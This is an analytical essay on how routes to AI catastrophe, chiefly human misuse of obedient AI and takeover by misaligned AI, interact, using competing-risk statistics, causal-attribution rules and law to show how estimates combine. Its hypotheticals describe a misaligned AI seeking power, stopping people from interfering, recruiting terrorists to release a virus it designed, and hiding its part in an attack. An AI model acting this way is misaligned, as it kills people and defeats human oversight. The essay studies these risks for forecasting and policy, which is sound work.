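# Competing risks and protective interactions between routes to AI catastrophe

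## How one route to AI catastrophe can reduce the risk from another

People could use artificial intelligence (AI) to kill on a large scale or to seize power, or AI systems could themselves end human control over the future. Researchers often study these routes to catastrophe one at a time and estimate a probability for each. But a catastrophe by one route changes the chances of the others, and a smaller disaster or a technical property of the AI systems involved may also change them. Much of the literature holds that the routes make one another worse. Sometimes one route instead reduces the risk from another, and adding up the separate estimates then overstates the danger.

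### Misuse and takeover

Schemes for sorting catastrophic AI risks vary a good deal. Chin (2025) surveyed them in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* and judged the categories fairly subjective, but deliberate misuse and loss of control recur in some form in many of them. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, for example, covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

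Misuse is when people deliberately use AI to cause mass harm or seize power, and the AI does what they ask. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) introduces it with an attack that involved no AI. In March 1995 members of the cult Aum Shinrikyo released poison on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and seriously injuring 5,800. The worry is that AI could give such a group skills it lacks. In 2022 researchers changed an AI system for designing non-toxic drugs so that it rewarded toxicity instead of penalizing it. Within six hours it had generated 40,000 candidate chemical warfare agents.

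*It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), an essay on how the arrival of advanced AI might go wrong, stresses that an attacker with a candidate molecule must still obtain materials, manufacture the weapon and distribute it, all without detection. Its author thinks lack of knowledge holds attackers back most in the case of bioweapons, and expects AI to help defenders more than attackers in computer security.

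Misuse can happen without a weapon. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that is much better than humans at every kind of intellectual work. A few people with a near-monopoly on obedient AGI could rule everyone else, and the two philosophers doubt that anyone deserves to be trusted with that much power.

In a takeover, AI systems pursue goals that nobody intended and permanently remove human control, which can happen without any malicious person. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call a system aligned, roughly, when it aims at what the people who build or use it want from it, and misaligned when its goals differ from theirs. The usual argument that misalignment could end in takeover is that power and resources help with almost any goal, so a capable enough system would have a reason to accumulate them and to stop people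 from interfering. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence.

One objection is that extreme power may not serve a goal any better than moderate power, while trying to seize it has downsides. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that the downsides would be small for a sufficiently superior AI, and that an AI whose goal has no limits in time or space would keep benefiting from more resources. They call the argument credible but say that establishing it would take extensive empirical evidence.

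*It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* is more doubtful. Current models misread instructions, or follow the literal wording of a task and miss its point, but they generally do not pretend to do one task while secretly working towards an unrelated goal. It does not rule out that more capable models will. Warnings from within the AI industry revived public debate about this question in September 2026, according to ABC News' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026).

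### The disjunctive argument

Many people conclude that AI catastrophe is likely because there are several routes to it and any one would be enough. This is the disjunctive argument, named after the logical term for a statement of the form "A or B or C". In *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, Sotala makes this argument about powerful AI systems, saying that things could go wrong in many ways, "any one of which could lead to disaster". His scenarios differ in how an AI might become dangerously capable, how it might gain autonomy, and when it might turn against humanity. The same reasoning applies when misuse is included as another route.

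Showing that one scenario depends on an unlikely chain of events does not refute the argument, because the other scenarios still stand. The chance of catastrophe by at least one route is also never lower than the chance by the most likely route. How much higher it is depends on how the routes are related, which the argument alone does not specify.

*AI doom is not only disjunctive*, a reply to this framing, raises a risk estimate from 5.25% to about 25%, arguing that people will build a very large number of AGIs and that each is another chance to fail. It also grants that the outcomes are highly correlated. If the early systems turn out safe, the later ones probably will too, so each extra system adds less risk than it would if the outcomes were independent.

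Many writers also claim that the routes "combine, trigger, and reinforce one another", as Hendrycks and colleagues put it. In one of their examples, a company racing against its competitors saves money on information security, and one of its AI systems leaks to someone malicious. Hendrycks and colleagues also suggest that severe misuse could destabilize society and so make other catastrophes more likely. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) describes a slower process, in which local disruptions weaken democratic institutions, markets and social trust until a modest shock sets off a collapse.

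The most detailed story of this kind is the "hot mess" scenario in *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*. It begins with job losses that the public blames on AI. A terrorist group then uses AI in an attack that does significant but not catastrophic damage. The US government panics and bars all new models from general release, so the best systems are used only inside laboratories and for national security. China starts a secret program of its own. Eventually one side believes it has a temporary advantage and cannot resist striking first.

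These scenarios make it believable that routes can worsen one another, but they don't show how often or how strongly this happens, or rule out that one route can reduce the risk from another. Hendrycks and colleagues note that some of the catastrophes they outline are mutually incompatible, so they cannot all happen in the same world. One route can lower the risk from another in three main ways: preemption, forestalling and exclusion.

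### Preemption, forestalling and exclusion

A terminal catastrophe is an event after which no other route matters, such as human extinction or the permanent loss of human control. A survivable disaster, often called a warning shot, is a serious AI-caused harm after which society can still change course.

**Preemption** happens when one terminal catastrophe prevents the others by happening first. For example, if misaligned AI systems wipe out humanity in 2035, a terrorist group that would have released an engineered virus in 2040 can no longer do so. The takeover cuts the later risk of misuse to zero, but nobody benefits, because the catastrophe has already happened. Someone who counts both the takeover and the virus when adding up the risks counts the loss of the same world twice.

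**Forestalling** happens when a survivable disaster provokes a response that lowers the later risk from other routes. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told NDTV, an Indian broadcaster, that the chief executive of one AI company regarded a Chernobyl-scale disaster as the best case, because it would get governments to regulate. In Russell's fuller account, which Gardels quotes in *AI Has Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition*, the executive reasoned that governments will not step in before such a disaster, and that if they never do, a much bigger and perhaps irreversible catastrophe will follow. On this view, an attack with an AI-designed pathogen that killed thousands of people could reduce the risk of takeover if it led governments to halt development of more powerful systems.

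That outcome depends entirely on the response. The terrorist attack in the "hot mess" scenario is also survivable and provokes governments to act, but their actions feed an arms race. The executive's remark is a second-hand report of one unnamed insider's prediction. It shows that at least one person running an AI company takes forestalling seriously, but it is poor evidence that forestalling would work.

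**Exclusion** happens when two routes need opposite conditions, so both cannot be possible in the same world. Misuse and takeover look like such a pair. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that people cannot carry out a plan with an AGI they cannot control, so a misuse catastrophe seems to need a system that is at least partly aligned. A takeover needs a misaligned one. For example, a would-be dictator might order the world's only AGI to overthrow the government. If the system is aligned, the coup may succeed, but the AI will not take power for itself. The dictator cannot rely on a badly misaligned system, which may take power for itself.

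Either way, one of the two dangers is absent, so the world is safer than it would be with both, though it may still be very dangerous. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung consider both risks severe and describe the relation between them as a tradeoff that varies with context. Alignment comes in degrees, and the degree that misuse requires depends on the circumstances. A world with many AI systems could also contain some that obey malicious people and others that obey nobody, in which case both dangers would be present.

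A forecaster might report a low risk of takeover because she expects a pandemic to kill everyone first, or because she expects a smaller disaster to frighten governments into halting AI development. Her estimate could be the same in both cases, but only the second gives any reason for relief.

### Standalone, first-cause and occurrence probabilities

Most confusion about combined risks comes from adding the wrong kind of probability. Suppose, for example, that a patient has cancer and heart disease, either of which could be fatal within ten years. The probability that the cancer kills the patient in that time has at least two correct values, depending on what we assume about the heart disease.

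The standalone probability, which statisticians call the net probability, is the chance that the cancer would kill the patient within ten years if nothing else could. The first-cause probability, which they call the crude probability, is the chance that the cancer actually kills the patient in that time, when the heart disease may do so first. *Statistical Modeling of HIV, Tuberculosis, and Hepatitis B Transmission in Ghana* defines the crude probability as the probability of death from one cause with all other risks present. In *Cancer outcomes research*, Kalager, Adami and colleagues (2021) describe the net probability as belonging to a hypothetical world and the crude probability as belonging to the real one. They recommend the crude probability for planning health services, but often prefer the net probability for comparing populations because differences in deaths from other causes do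 not distort it.

*Monitoring Temporal Trends in Cancer Survival* gives the example of a 50-year-old and an 80-year-old with the same cancer mortality rates. The 80-year-old has a lower first-cause probability of dying of cancer because older people are more likely to die of something else first. This is preemption, and it doesn't benefit the older patient.

The occurrence probability is the chance that an event happens in the actual world, whether or not another came before it. A patient can die only once, so for death from a particular cause, it equals the first-cause probability. The two probabilities can differ when the event is an illness becoming incurable. Suppose a patient's heart disease becomes incurable in March and their cancer in June. This case counts toward the cancer's occurrence probability but not its first-cause probability, because the heart disease was already incurable.

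A small group might use obedient AI systems to set up a permanent dictatorship, and a later, misaligned system might then seize control from the dictators. The AI takeover would still occur, but misuse would already have caused a terminal catastrophe.

First-cause probabilities for the same period add up to the total risk if the list of routes is complete and each terminal catastrophe is counted under exactly one route. Adding occurrence probabilities counts a world twice if two catastrophes happen in it. Each standalone probability describes a different hypothetical world with only one route, so their sum need not equal the actual risk, and the formula for the total depends on how the routes interact. For example, forestalling can make the standalone probability of takeover higher than its actual probability, because in a world where takeover is the only route, no misuse disaster alarms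 governments into a halt.

Published estimates such as "a 10% chance of AI takeover" often don't specify whether the probability assumes that no other catastrophe happens first or accounts for the chance that one does.

Demographers and reliability engineers both study competing risks, in which a person dies of whichever disease kills first or a machine stops when its first essential part fails. Birnbaum's *On the Mathematics of Competing Risks* (1979) traces the theory to Daniel Bernoulli's eighteenth-century work on smallpox. Bernoulli already faced the central difficulty, which is that nobody can observe how long a person who died of smallpox would otherwise have lived.

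## Assigning a catastrophe with several causes to one route

Suppose a misaligned AI system wants people out of its way but has no laboratory. It designs a lethal virus and sends the design to a terrorist group that already wants to kill everyone. The group makes and releases the virus, and nobody survives. The extinction could count as misuse, because terrorists used AI to kill, or as takeover, because the AI system was pursuing its own goal.

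First-cause probabilities add up to the total risk only if a forecaster counts each catastrophe under exactly one route. Before estimating anything, she has to decide what counts as a catastrophe, what period the forecast covers, and which route to assign a catastrophe to when it has several causes.

### The endpoint and the period

Forecasters have used very different endpoints. In a 2022 Forecasting Research Institute tournament, 169 people estimated catastrophic risks, and Hadshar wrote up the AI results with the institute. The AI experts' median estimate was a 12% chance that by 2100 AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of humanity within five years, but only a 3% chance that AI would reduce the population below 5,000. The deadline made an even bigger difference, as their median for the 10% threshold was 0.35% by 2030.

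Humanity can survive a disaster that kills a tenth of people, so a second can follow by a different route. Both would count unless the forecaster asks only about the first. The threshold of 5,000 survivors has a different fault. It excludes a permanent dictatorship, or permanent rule by AI systems, that leaves billions of people alive.

*All of Jhrosenberg's Comments + Replies* describes a forecasting project with a broader endpoint that covered both extinction and "unrecoverable collapse". Collapse meant world output below $1 trillion a year, or a population below 1 million, for at least a million years. A prosperous world under permanent AI control would still not qualify. Anyone comparing misuse with takeover needs an endpoint that includes permanent loss of control, either to AI systems or to a few people.

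Dates can be ambiguous too. If the terrorists release the virus in December 2099 and the last person dies in 2101, it's unclear whether a forecast "by 2100" covers the catastrophe. It makes sense to date the catastrophe from the moment when nobody could stop the virus any longer, since no other route matters after that.

### The initiating cause

Health statisticians have long had to choose one cause for each death. According to WHO's *Cause of death*, an international conference agreed in 1948 to tabulate deaths by their underlying cause, the disease or injury that "initiated the train of morbid events leading directly to death". For accidents and violence, the underlying cause is the circumstances that produced the fatal injury.

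Suppose a man with diabetes falls off a ladder, breaks his hip, catches pneumonia in hospital and dies. His death is counted under the fall. According to INED, the French institute for demographic studies, the doctor describes the chain of events in Part I of the death certificate and lists other important conditions, such as the diabetes, in Part II. According to the CDC's *Instruction Manual* for coding US deaths, a death often results from two or more conditions, which may be unrelated or may cause one another, but coders still pick one. The World Health Organization offers software that applies the selection rules consistently, so two countries with identical certificates should get identical statistics.

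Under this rule, the extinction in the example counts as takeover because the AI system started the chain by designing the virus and approaching the group. In another version, the terrorists approach the AI system and ask for a virus, and it helps them only because human extinction suits its own goal. The extinction then counts as misuse because the terrorists started the chain, even though the people, the AI system and the virus are the same.

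It is also unclear how far back to trace the causes. A company trained the AI system, and somebody founded the company. Stanford HAI's *Humans Use Counterfactuals to Reason About Causality. Can AI?* points out that a causal chain could in principle go back to the Big Bang, but people pick out only a few causes that are useful to them. Doctors avoid the problem because the WHO definition allows only diseases, injuries and the circumstances of an accident or violence. A forecaster could set a similar limit by starting from the first act by a person or an AI system that aimed at the catastrophe. Careless training by the company would then not count as the initiating cause.

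### The last cause

Another simple rule is to classify a catastrophe by the last cause before the harm. The last deliberate act was the terrorists' release of the virus, so the extinction counts as misuse no matter who made first contact. Investigators can often establish who released a weapon even when they know little about how it came to exist.

An AI system without a laboratory has to work through people. If every takeover that relies on people counts as misuse, the estimate for takeover will be low no matter how dangerous misaligned systems are. Limiting misuse to deliberate acts removes only some of these cases, because it excludes a courier whom the AI system tricks into opening a vial but still includes a terrorist whom it recruits.

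Sorting catastrophes by weapon can have the same effect. Chin's scheme classifies chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks as intentional and caused by humans, because Chin thinks they arise from the misuse of capable models. A forecaster who puts every engineered pandemic in that category classifies the example as misuse without considering the AI system's goal.

### The but-for test

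Lawyers often ask whether the harm would have happened but for a particular act. In Stanford HAI's example, a pedestrian in a crosswalk would not have been injured if the driver had not sped through a red light, so the speeding caused the injury.

The terrorists would have had no virus without the AI system, and nobody else would have made or released it. The AI system's act and the terrorists' act are both but-for causes of the extinction, so a forecaster who counts every but-for cause records the same extinction under both misuse and takeover.

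The test can also fail to find any cause. Suppose the terrorists release a virus that they designed themselves, and on the same day a misaligned AI system releases a different one. Either virus alone would have killed everyone just as quickly, which philosophers call overdetermination. Humanity would still have died out if only one of the two had acted, so neither act passes the test and the extinction counts under no route.

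A related problem arises when one virus is faster. Suppose the terrorists' virus kills everyone by June, while the AI system's virus is already spreading and would have killed everyone by December. The terrorists clearly caused the extinction, but it would have happened without them. Philosophers call this late preemption, because only the outcome itself stops the backup process. In their usual example, two children throw rocks at a bottle, and the first rock to arrive breaks it just before the second would have.

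Describing outcomes too precisely creates too many causes. If extinction in June is a different event from extinction in December, one could argue that only the terrorists caused the June extinction. But a doctor whose treatment kept the last survivor alive from May until June would also be a cause of it.

### The Halpern-Pearl account

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a more sophisticated test. Roughly, an event is a cause if the outcome would have been different without it while certain other facts stay as they actually were. The version that Halpern published in 2015 handles the fast and slow viruses as follows. Each variable equals 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false:

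- T: the terrorists release their virus.
- M: the misaligned AI system releases its virus.
- K<sub>T</sub> = T: the terrorists' virus kills everyone if they release it.
- K<sub>M</sub> = M × (1 − K<sub>T</sub>): the AI system's virus kills everyone if the terrorists' virus has not already done so.
- E = K<sub>T</sub> + K<sub>M</sub>: humanity dies out if either virus kills everyone.

In the actual world T and M are both 1, so K<sub>T</sub> = 1, K<sub>M</sub> = 0 and E = 1. An ordinary but-for test sets T to 0, which makes K<sub>M</sub> equal to 1 and leaves E at 1. Halpern and Pearl allow us to hold K<sub>M</sub> at its actual value of 0, since the AI system's virus did not kill everyone. With T = 0 and K<sub>M</sub> = 0, E is 0, so the terrorists' release was a cause. Setting M to 0 leaves E at 1 whichever actual facts we hold fixed, so the AI system's release was not a cause.

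When the two viruses together kill everyone, Halpern's 2015 version treats the two releases jointly as the cause and each release as part of it. Earlier versions treat each release as a separate cause. The extinction no longer goes uncounted under any of these versions.

The result depends on which variables the model includes. If we leave out K<sub>T</sub> and K<sub>M</sub> and keep only the two releases and the extinction, the fast virus and the slow virus look the same. The account also does not help with the original example, where the AI system designs the virus and the terrorists release it. Both are causes, as they were under the but-for test, so a forecaster who wants one route per catastrophe still has to choose between them.

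### A separate hybrid category

She could instead give such cases their own category. Chin has a heading for risks that come from a combination of humans and AI, and notes that when several agents interact, it may be impossible to trace the harm to any one of them.

Suppose a forecaster imagines 100 equally likely futures, of which 20 end in extinction. People using obedient AI cause the extinction in 8 of those 20, and misaligned AI acting without human allies causes it in 6. The other 6 require both a misaligned system and a terrorist group, as in the example. The AI system makes first contact in 4 of these, and the terrorists do in 2. The forecaster would report the following numbers under each rule.

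| Rule | Misuse | Takeover | Hybrid | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initiating cause | 10 | 10 | none | 20 |
| Last deliberate act | 14 | 6 | none | 20 |
| But-for test | 14 | 12 | none | 26 |
| Hybrid category | 8 | 6 | 6 | 20 |

A forecaster with the same beliefs about the future could report that takeover is as likely as misuse or less than half as likely, depending on her rule for assigning catastrophes with several causes to one route. Two forecasters who seem to disagree about takeover may therefore only be using different rules.

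The hybrid category keeps the most information, since a reader can assign the 6 mixed cases to either route. It needs a strict definition, because nearly every case would count as hybrid if any contribution from the other route were enough. Almost every misuse catastrophe involves an AI system whose safeguards failed, and almost every takeover involves people who gave the system access to something. One workable definition requires that a person and an AI system each aimed at a catastrophic outcome and that neither would have succeeded without the other.

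### Attributable fractions

Epidemiologists use the term attributable fraction for the share of cases that would not have happened without a given cause. Of the 20 futures that end in extinction, removing misuse prevents 14, or 70%, and removing takeover prevents 12, or 60%. The fractions add up to 130% because removing either route prevents the 6 hybrid catastrophes, so both fractions include them.

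If all 20 had needed both causes, each fraction would be 100% and the sum would be 200%. A real example is phenylketonuria, an inherited disorder that damages the brain of a child who has the faulty genes and eats a normal diet. Either different genes or a special diet started early enough would prevent the damage, so all of it is attributable to genes and all of it is also attributable to diet.

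Attributable fractions can therefore add up to more than 100%. If misuse accounts for 70% of the risk, takeover can still account for more than 30%.

The sum can also fall below 100%. Suppose route A alone would bring a 20% risk of catastrophe, route B alone would bring 10%, and the two together bring 22%. Removing A lowers the risk by 12 points, which is 55% of the total. Removing B lowers it by 2 points, or 9%. About a third of the risk is attributable to neither route, because if we removed one, the other would often still cause the catastrophe.

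### Shapley values

If someone needs shares that add up to the total risk, they can use the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing the gains of a joint project among its members. We add the routes one at a time, note how much each raises the total risk, and average each route's increase over every possible order.

If A comes first, it adds 20 points and B then adds 2. If B comes first, it adds 10 points and A then adds 12. The average is (20 + 12) / 2 = 16 points for A and (10 + 2) / 2 = 6 points for B, for a total of 22.

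These risks could arise if, out of 100 futures, 12 were headed for catastrophe through A only, 2 through B only, and 8 through both. The Shapley value splits the 8 shared futures equally, so A gets 16 points, but this share is a convention for dividing the total, not the probability of any event. First-cause probabilities instead assign each shared future to the route that would cause catastrophe first. If B is always faster, A gets 12 points and B gets 10.

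In the example of the terrorists and the AI system, neither could have caused the catastrophe without the other, so each gets half. This holds even if designing the virus took great skill and releasing it took almost none, because Shapley's method counts only how much the total changes when each contributor is added. The shares also depend on how finely we divide the causes. If we list the laboratory that made the virus separately from the terrorists who released it, each of the three necessary contributors gets a third, so the AI system's share falls even though the catastrophe is the same.

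A Shapley share can be negative. Suppose route A alone brings a risk of 20%, route B alone brings 2%, and both together bring 10%, because small disasters from B often forestall A. A's share is then 14 percentage points and B's is −4. A forecaster needs the standalone probabilities to calculate these shares, but nobody can observe them.

### When nobody knows the cause

Fractional counts can also represent uncertainty about which outcome occurred. *Semiparametric regression and risk prediction with competing risks data* (Bakoyannis, Zhang and Yiannoutsos, 2020) analyzed records of HIV patients in East Africa who had stopped coming to their clinics. Some had died without the clinic learning of it, and others had left care. Outreach workers could trace only a small subset. The paper used the patients with known outcomes to estimate the probability of each outcome for the rest, so an untraced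 patient might count as 0.3 of a death and 0.7 of a departure.

After an AI disaster, investigators might similarly conclude that there is a 70% chance the system was pursuing its own aim. That is different from saying that its aim was 70% of the cause. More evidence could move the probability to 0 or 100%, whereas in the original example everyone knows all the facts and the cause is still mixed.

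The method also assumes that, among patients with the same recorded characteristics, whether the researchers know the outcome does not depend on what the outcome was. This assumption could easily fail for AI. A misaligned system might hide its part in an attack, and takeover would then be missing from the records more often than misuse. There is also no set of past AI catastrophes with known causes from which to estimate the probabilities.

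### Causation in the law

The law often doesn't require choosing a single cause. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, requires large AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. *California SB 53* (2025), an unofficial copy in the AGORA collection of AI laws, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model will "materially contribute" to a certain level of harm. A single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage.

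The incident must also involve the model doing at least one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be a crime if a human did it, such as murder or theft; or evading the control of its developer or user.

The example of the terrorists and the AI system meets the condition about weapons and probably the one about evading control. Since one is enough, nobody has to decide whether it was misuse or takeover, and the terrorists' contribution does not cancel the developer's. But the law's definitions do not specify how large a contribution must be to be material. The law excludes risks from information that was publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. This exclusion works rather like a but-for test,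 because it rules out help that the terrorists could have found elsewhere.

SB 53 requires both the threshold level of harm and one of the listed kinds of conduct for a risk to count as catastrophic. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* misleadingly lists the two as alternatives, which would make any evasion of control a catastrophic risk even if it hurt nobody. The same summary contrasts SB 53 with New York's RAISE Act, then a bill with a narrower standard, under which the harm had to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. Under that standard, a developer could more easily argue that a conspiracy between its model and a terrorist group was not a probable consequence of its activities.

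SB 53 mostly governs what developers must plan for and disclose, while tort law largely determines whether they owe compensation. According to Justia's *CACI No. 430. Causation*, which covers a standard California jury instruction, the state's courts ask whether the conduct was a substantial factor in bringing about the injury. This test usually gives the same answer as the but-for test, but it also prevents two people who each did enough to cause an injury from both escaping liability by arguing that the other would have caused it anyway.

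Courts do not automatically blame the last person to act. Under a criminal jury instruction from the New York State Courts, a defendant can still be liable for a death after a third person intervenes if that person's act was a normal or foreseeable consequence of the defendant's conduct, since an injury may have more than one cause.

Foreseeability could be hard to prove when an AI system behaves in a way that surprises its developer. Abungu (2026) argues that this should not protect developers, because AI is opaque and unpredictable partly due to their own decisions to prioritize accuracy and efficiency. On that view, US courts should relax the standard in favor of plaintiffs. The European Union's new product liability rules instead ease the burden of proof through presumptions. Courts will presume that a product is defective if, for instance, the manufacturer fails to disclose certain information.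 They will then presume that the defect caused the damage if the two are consistent or if causation is excessively difficult to prove (Faegre Drinker, 2025).

### Causation in forecasting questions

Forecasters in the 2022 tournament estimated the probability that AI "will cause human extinction or reduce the global population below 5,000". Hadshar also reports an estimate for engineered pathogens, which most participants gave in a survey after the tournament. The superforecasters, people with a strong record on earlier questions, gave median estimates of 0.38% for AI and 0.01% for engineered pathogens by 2100. A virus designed by AI and released by terrorists seems to fit both descriptions. The AI question also doesn't distinguish misuse from takeover, so the 0.38% is not an estimate of takeover alone.

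Questions on public forecasting sites often use causal phrases that readers can interpret in several ways. On Metaculus, *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000* (lbiii, 2024) uses only the word "cause", and 76 forecasters put the chance at 2%. Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2018) includes a question on whether a global catastrophe, if one occurs, will be "due to an artificial intelligence failure-mode". The forecast was 30% at one point and 27% more recently. The virus in the example fits that phrase fairly well, since the AI system was pursuing a goal that nobody intended. If an obedient system had designed the same virus because the terrorists asked for it, it would be less obvious that the AI had failed, and forecasters will have differed on whether to count such cases.

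Prediction markets sometimes state when an incident counts as caused by AI. In Manifold's *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses*, an incident counts only if it is a direct consequence of the AI's decisions, actions or output and would not have happened without the AI. The example meets the second condition, but traders could argue over whether it meets the first, because terrorists had to manufacture and release the virus.

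Another market on Manifold is about which organization's AI will wipe out humanity, if any does. The answer is the developer of the system that is "most causally responsible". If several systems jointly cause the extinction, every organization whose system was a necessary contributor counts. This rule works when each system supplies something the others lack. But if two systems each release a virus that would have been enough on its own, neither was necessary, so under a strict reading the market has no answer.

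### Which rule to use

For forecasting, the hybrid category is the best choice because it counts each catastrophe once and lets readers who prefer another rule reassign the mixed cases. A forecaster who can report only two numbers should classify each catastrophe by its initiating cause and state where the chain begins. Classifying by the last cause is easier but misses takeovers that work through people.

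For prevention, the but-for test is more useful than Shapley shares because it counts mixed cases twice, once under each cause. A government could save the same people by stopping the AI system from designing the virus or by stopping the terrorists from making it, so officials comparing these options should give each full credit. Where either cause would have been enough on its own, the test correctly gives neither any credit, since removing only one saves nobody. Shapley shares would mislead a government in both situations because they give each cause half the credit.

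For liability, the substantial-factor test is better than any rule that selects one cause. A developer whose negligence contributed to a disaster should not escape liability just because terrorists were also guilty, or because another company's system would have caused the same disaster a day later.

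## Combining route probabilities into a total

Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance that a small group will use obedient AI to set up a dictatorship that people can never overthrow, and a 20% chance that misaligned AI systems will take control. The total risk could be from 20% to 30%, depending on how likely both catastrophes are to happen in the same future.

### Inclusion-exclusion and the bounds

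Imagine 100 equally likely futures. The dictatorship happens in 10 of them and the takeover in 20. Some futures may contain both, because AI systems could later seize control from the dictators. Adding 10 and 20 counts those futures twice, so we subtract them once:

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

The inclusion-exclusion rule gives the total probability of catastrophe from two routes, A and B, as the sum of their probabilities minus the overlap, P(A and B). The overlap cannot be negative, so the total is never more than the sum. The overlap also cannot exceed the smaller probability, so the total is never less than the larger one. If the two probabilities sum to more than 100%, the routes must overlap. For example, if a forecaster puts them at 60% and 70%, the probability that both catastrophes happen must be at least 30%.

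With three routes, we add their probabilities, subtract the overlap of each pair, and then add back the futures that contain all three catastrophes, since the subtraction has removed them completely. Ten routes would require 1,023 terms, and nobody has estimates for most of them. We can calculate the bounds without estimating overlap, but they become very wide with many routes. Ten routes of 5% each could give any total from 5% to 50%.

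Forecasters often avoid the problem by assuming independence, so that learning one catastrophe will happen would not change the probability of another. According to *Beyond Simple Existential Risk*, people who study threats to humanity's survival typically treat them as nearly independent. Under this assumption, the chance of avoiding every catastrophe is the product of the chances of avoiding each. For the dictatorship and the takeover, that chance is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, so the total risk is 28%. For ten routes of 5% each, the total risk is about 40%.

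Routes to AI catastrophe probably aren't independent, since they involve the same technology, companies and governments. The total calculated as if they were independent is still a useful benchmark.

### What each kind of probability adds up to

First-cause probabilities add up to the total. With two routes, the sum of the occurrence probabilities exceeds the total by the probability that both occur, which is zero if both routes end in human extinction.

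The bounds do not apply to standalone probabilities, since each describes a different hypothetical world. In the earlier example of 100 futures, misuse alone causes 8 extinctions, takeover alone causes 6, and another 6 require both. The standalone probabilities of 8% and 6% add up to 14%, but the total risk is 20%. Routes are superadditive when, as here, their total risk exceeds the sum of their standalone probabilities.

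Forestalling has the opposite effect. In another earlier example, two routes had standalone probabilities of 20% and 2%, but small disasters from the less likely route often forestalled the more likely one, so the total was 10%. Someone who treated the larger standalone probability as a minimum would have overestimated the risk by at least a factor of two.

### Routes of 10% and 20%

Here are four ways to combine the forecaster's estimates, treating both as occurrence probabilities:

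| Relation between the routes | Futures with both, out of 100 | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| Nested: every dictatorship ends in an AI takeover | 10 | 20% |
| Shared cause: both need AI progress to continue | 4 | 26% |
| Independent | 2 | 28% |
| Exclusive: the two never happen in the same future | 0 | 30% |

In the shared-cause case, there is a 50% chance that AI progress stalls before the technology becomes dangerous, in which case neither catastrophe happens. If progress continues, the dictatorship has a 20% chance and the takeover a 40% chance, independently of each other. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then 1 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 52%, so the total risk is 0.5 × 52% = 26%.

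If two routes have probabilities of 10% and 20% and neither affects the other, the total probability is 28%. This is two points below their sum because the sum counts the 2% chance that both occur twice. A published total of 28% therefore doesn't show that one route protects against the other. The gap is tiny when the probabilities are small and grows as they increase. Independent routes of 1% and 2% give a total of 2.98%, while independent routes of 50% and 60% give 80%, compared with a sum of 110%.

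A total below 28% doesn't prove protection either. In the shared-cause case, no dictatorship prevents a takeover. Four of the 10 futures with a dictatorship also contain a takeover, so learning that there will be a dictatorship raises the chance of takeover from 20% to 40%. The total is lower because the catastrophes cluster in the same futures, leaving more futures with neither. A policy that prevented every dictatorship would leave the chance of takeover at 20% in this case, but would raise it if dictatorships had been preventing takeovers.

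The strength of this effect depends on how many worlds are dangerous. Let *a* and *b* be the two routes' probabilities and *d* the share of worlds that are dangerous. If the routes are independent within the dangerous worlds, their probabilities there are *a*/*d* and *b*/*d*, and the total is

*a* + *b* − *ab*/*d*

The total is 28% if every world is dangerous and 22% if a quarter are. If a fifth are, a takeover is certain in every dangerous world, so the total is 20%. The same two estimates can therefore give any total from 20% to 28%, even when neither route affects the other.

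### Why exclusion raises the total

The total is highest, at 30%, when the routes exclude each other. If a dictatorship happens in 10 out of 100 futures and a takeover in 20, then 30 futures contain a catastrophe if none contains both, and fewer do if some contain both. Exclusion is also one way a route can reduce the risk from another, but the table doesn't show that effect because it holds the routes' probabilities fixed at 10% and 20%.

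A protective effect has to work by lowering a route's own probability. Suppose that in every world dictatorship has a 20% chance and AI takeover a 40% chance, independently, for a total of 52%. Now suppose that people can control AI in half of the worlds, where only dictatorship is possible, and cannot control it in the other half, where only takeover is possible. The probability of dictatorship falls to 10%, that of takeover to 20%, and the total to 30%. If the two probabilities had halved while the routes stayed independent, the total would have been 28%. All of the protection therefore comes from the lower probabilities, and the total is two points higher because the routes never coincide. Real systems may not divide this cleanly, though Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that many current techniques for aligning AI plausibly make catastrophic misuse more likely.

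Preemption also lowers a route's probability, but it doesn't change the total. Suppose misuse and takeover would each end in extinction, with independent standalone probabilities of 10% and 20%, and misuse would always come first. In 2 of 100 futures, a takeover that would otherwise have happened doesn't, because misuse has already killed everyone. Takeover then causes extinction in 18 futures and misuse in 10, for a total of 28%. If takeover always came first, it would cause extinction in 20 futures and misuse in 8, again totaling 28%. Each route's share depends on the hazards, which are the chances per unit of time that each catastrophe happens, given that none has happened yet.

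Forestalling can bring the total below any in the table. If survivable misuse disasters frightened governments into precautions that halved the probability of takeover from 20% to 10%, and the probability of dictatorship stayed at 10%, the total for independent routes would be 19%.

### Fault trees

Engineers face the same problem when a machine can fail in several ways. They often draw a fault tree, which starts with the failure at the top and works down through the events that could produce it. An OR gate means any one of the events below it is enough to cause the event above, and an AND gate means all of them have to happen. *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002) sets out the method for NASA.

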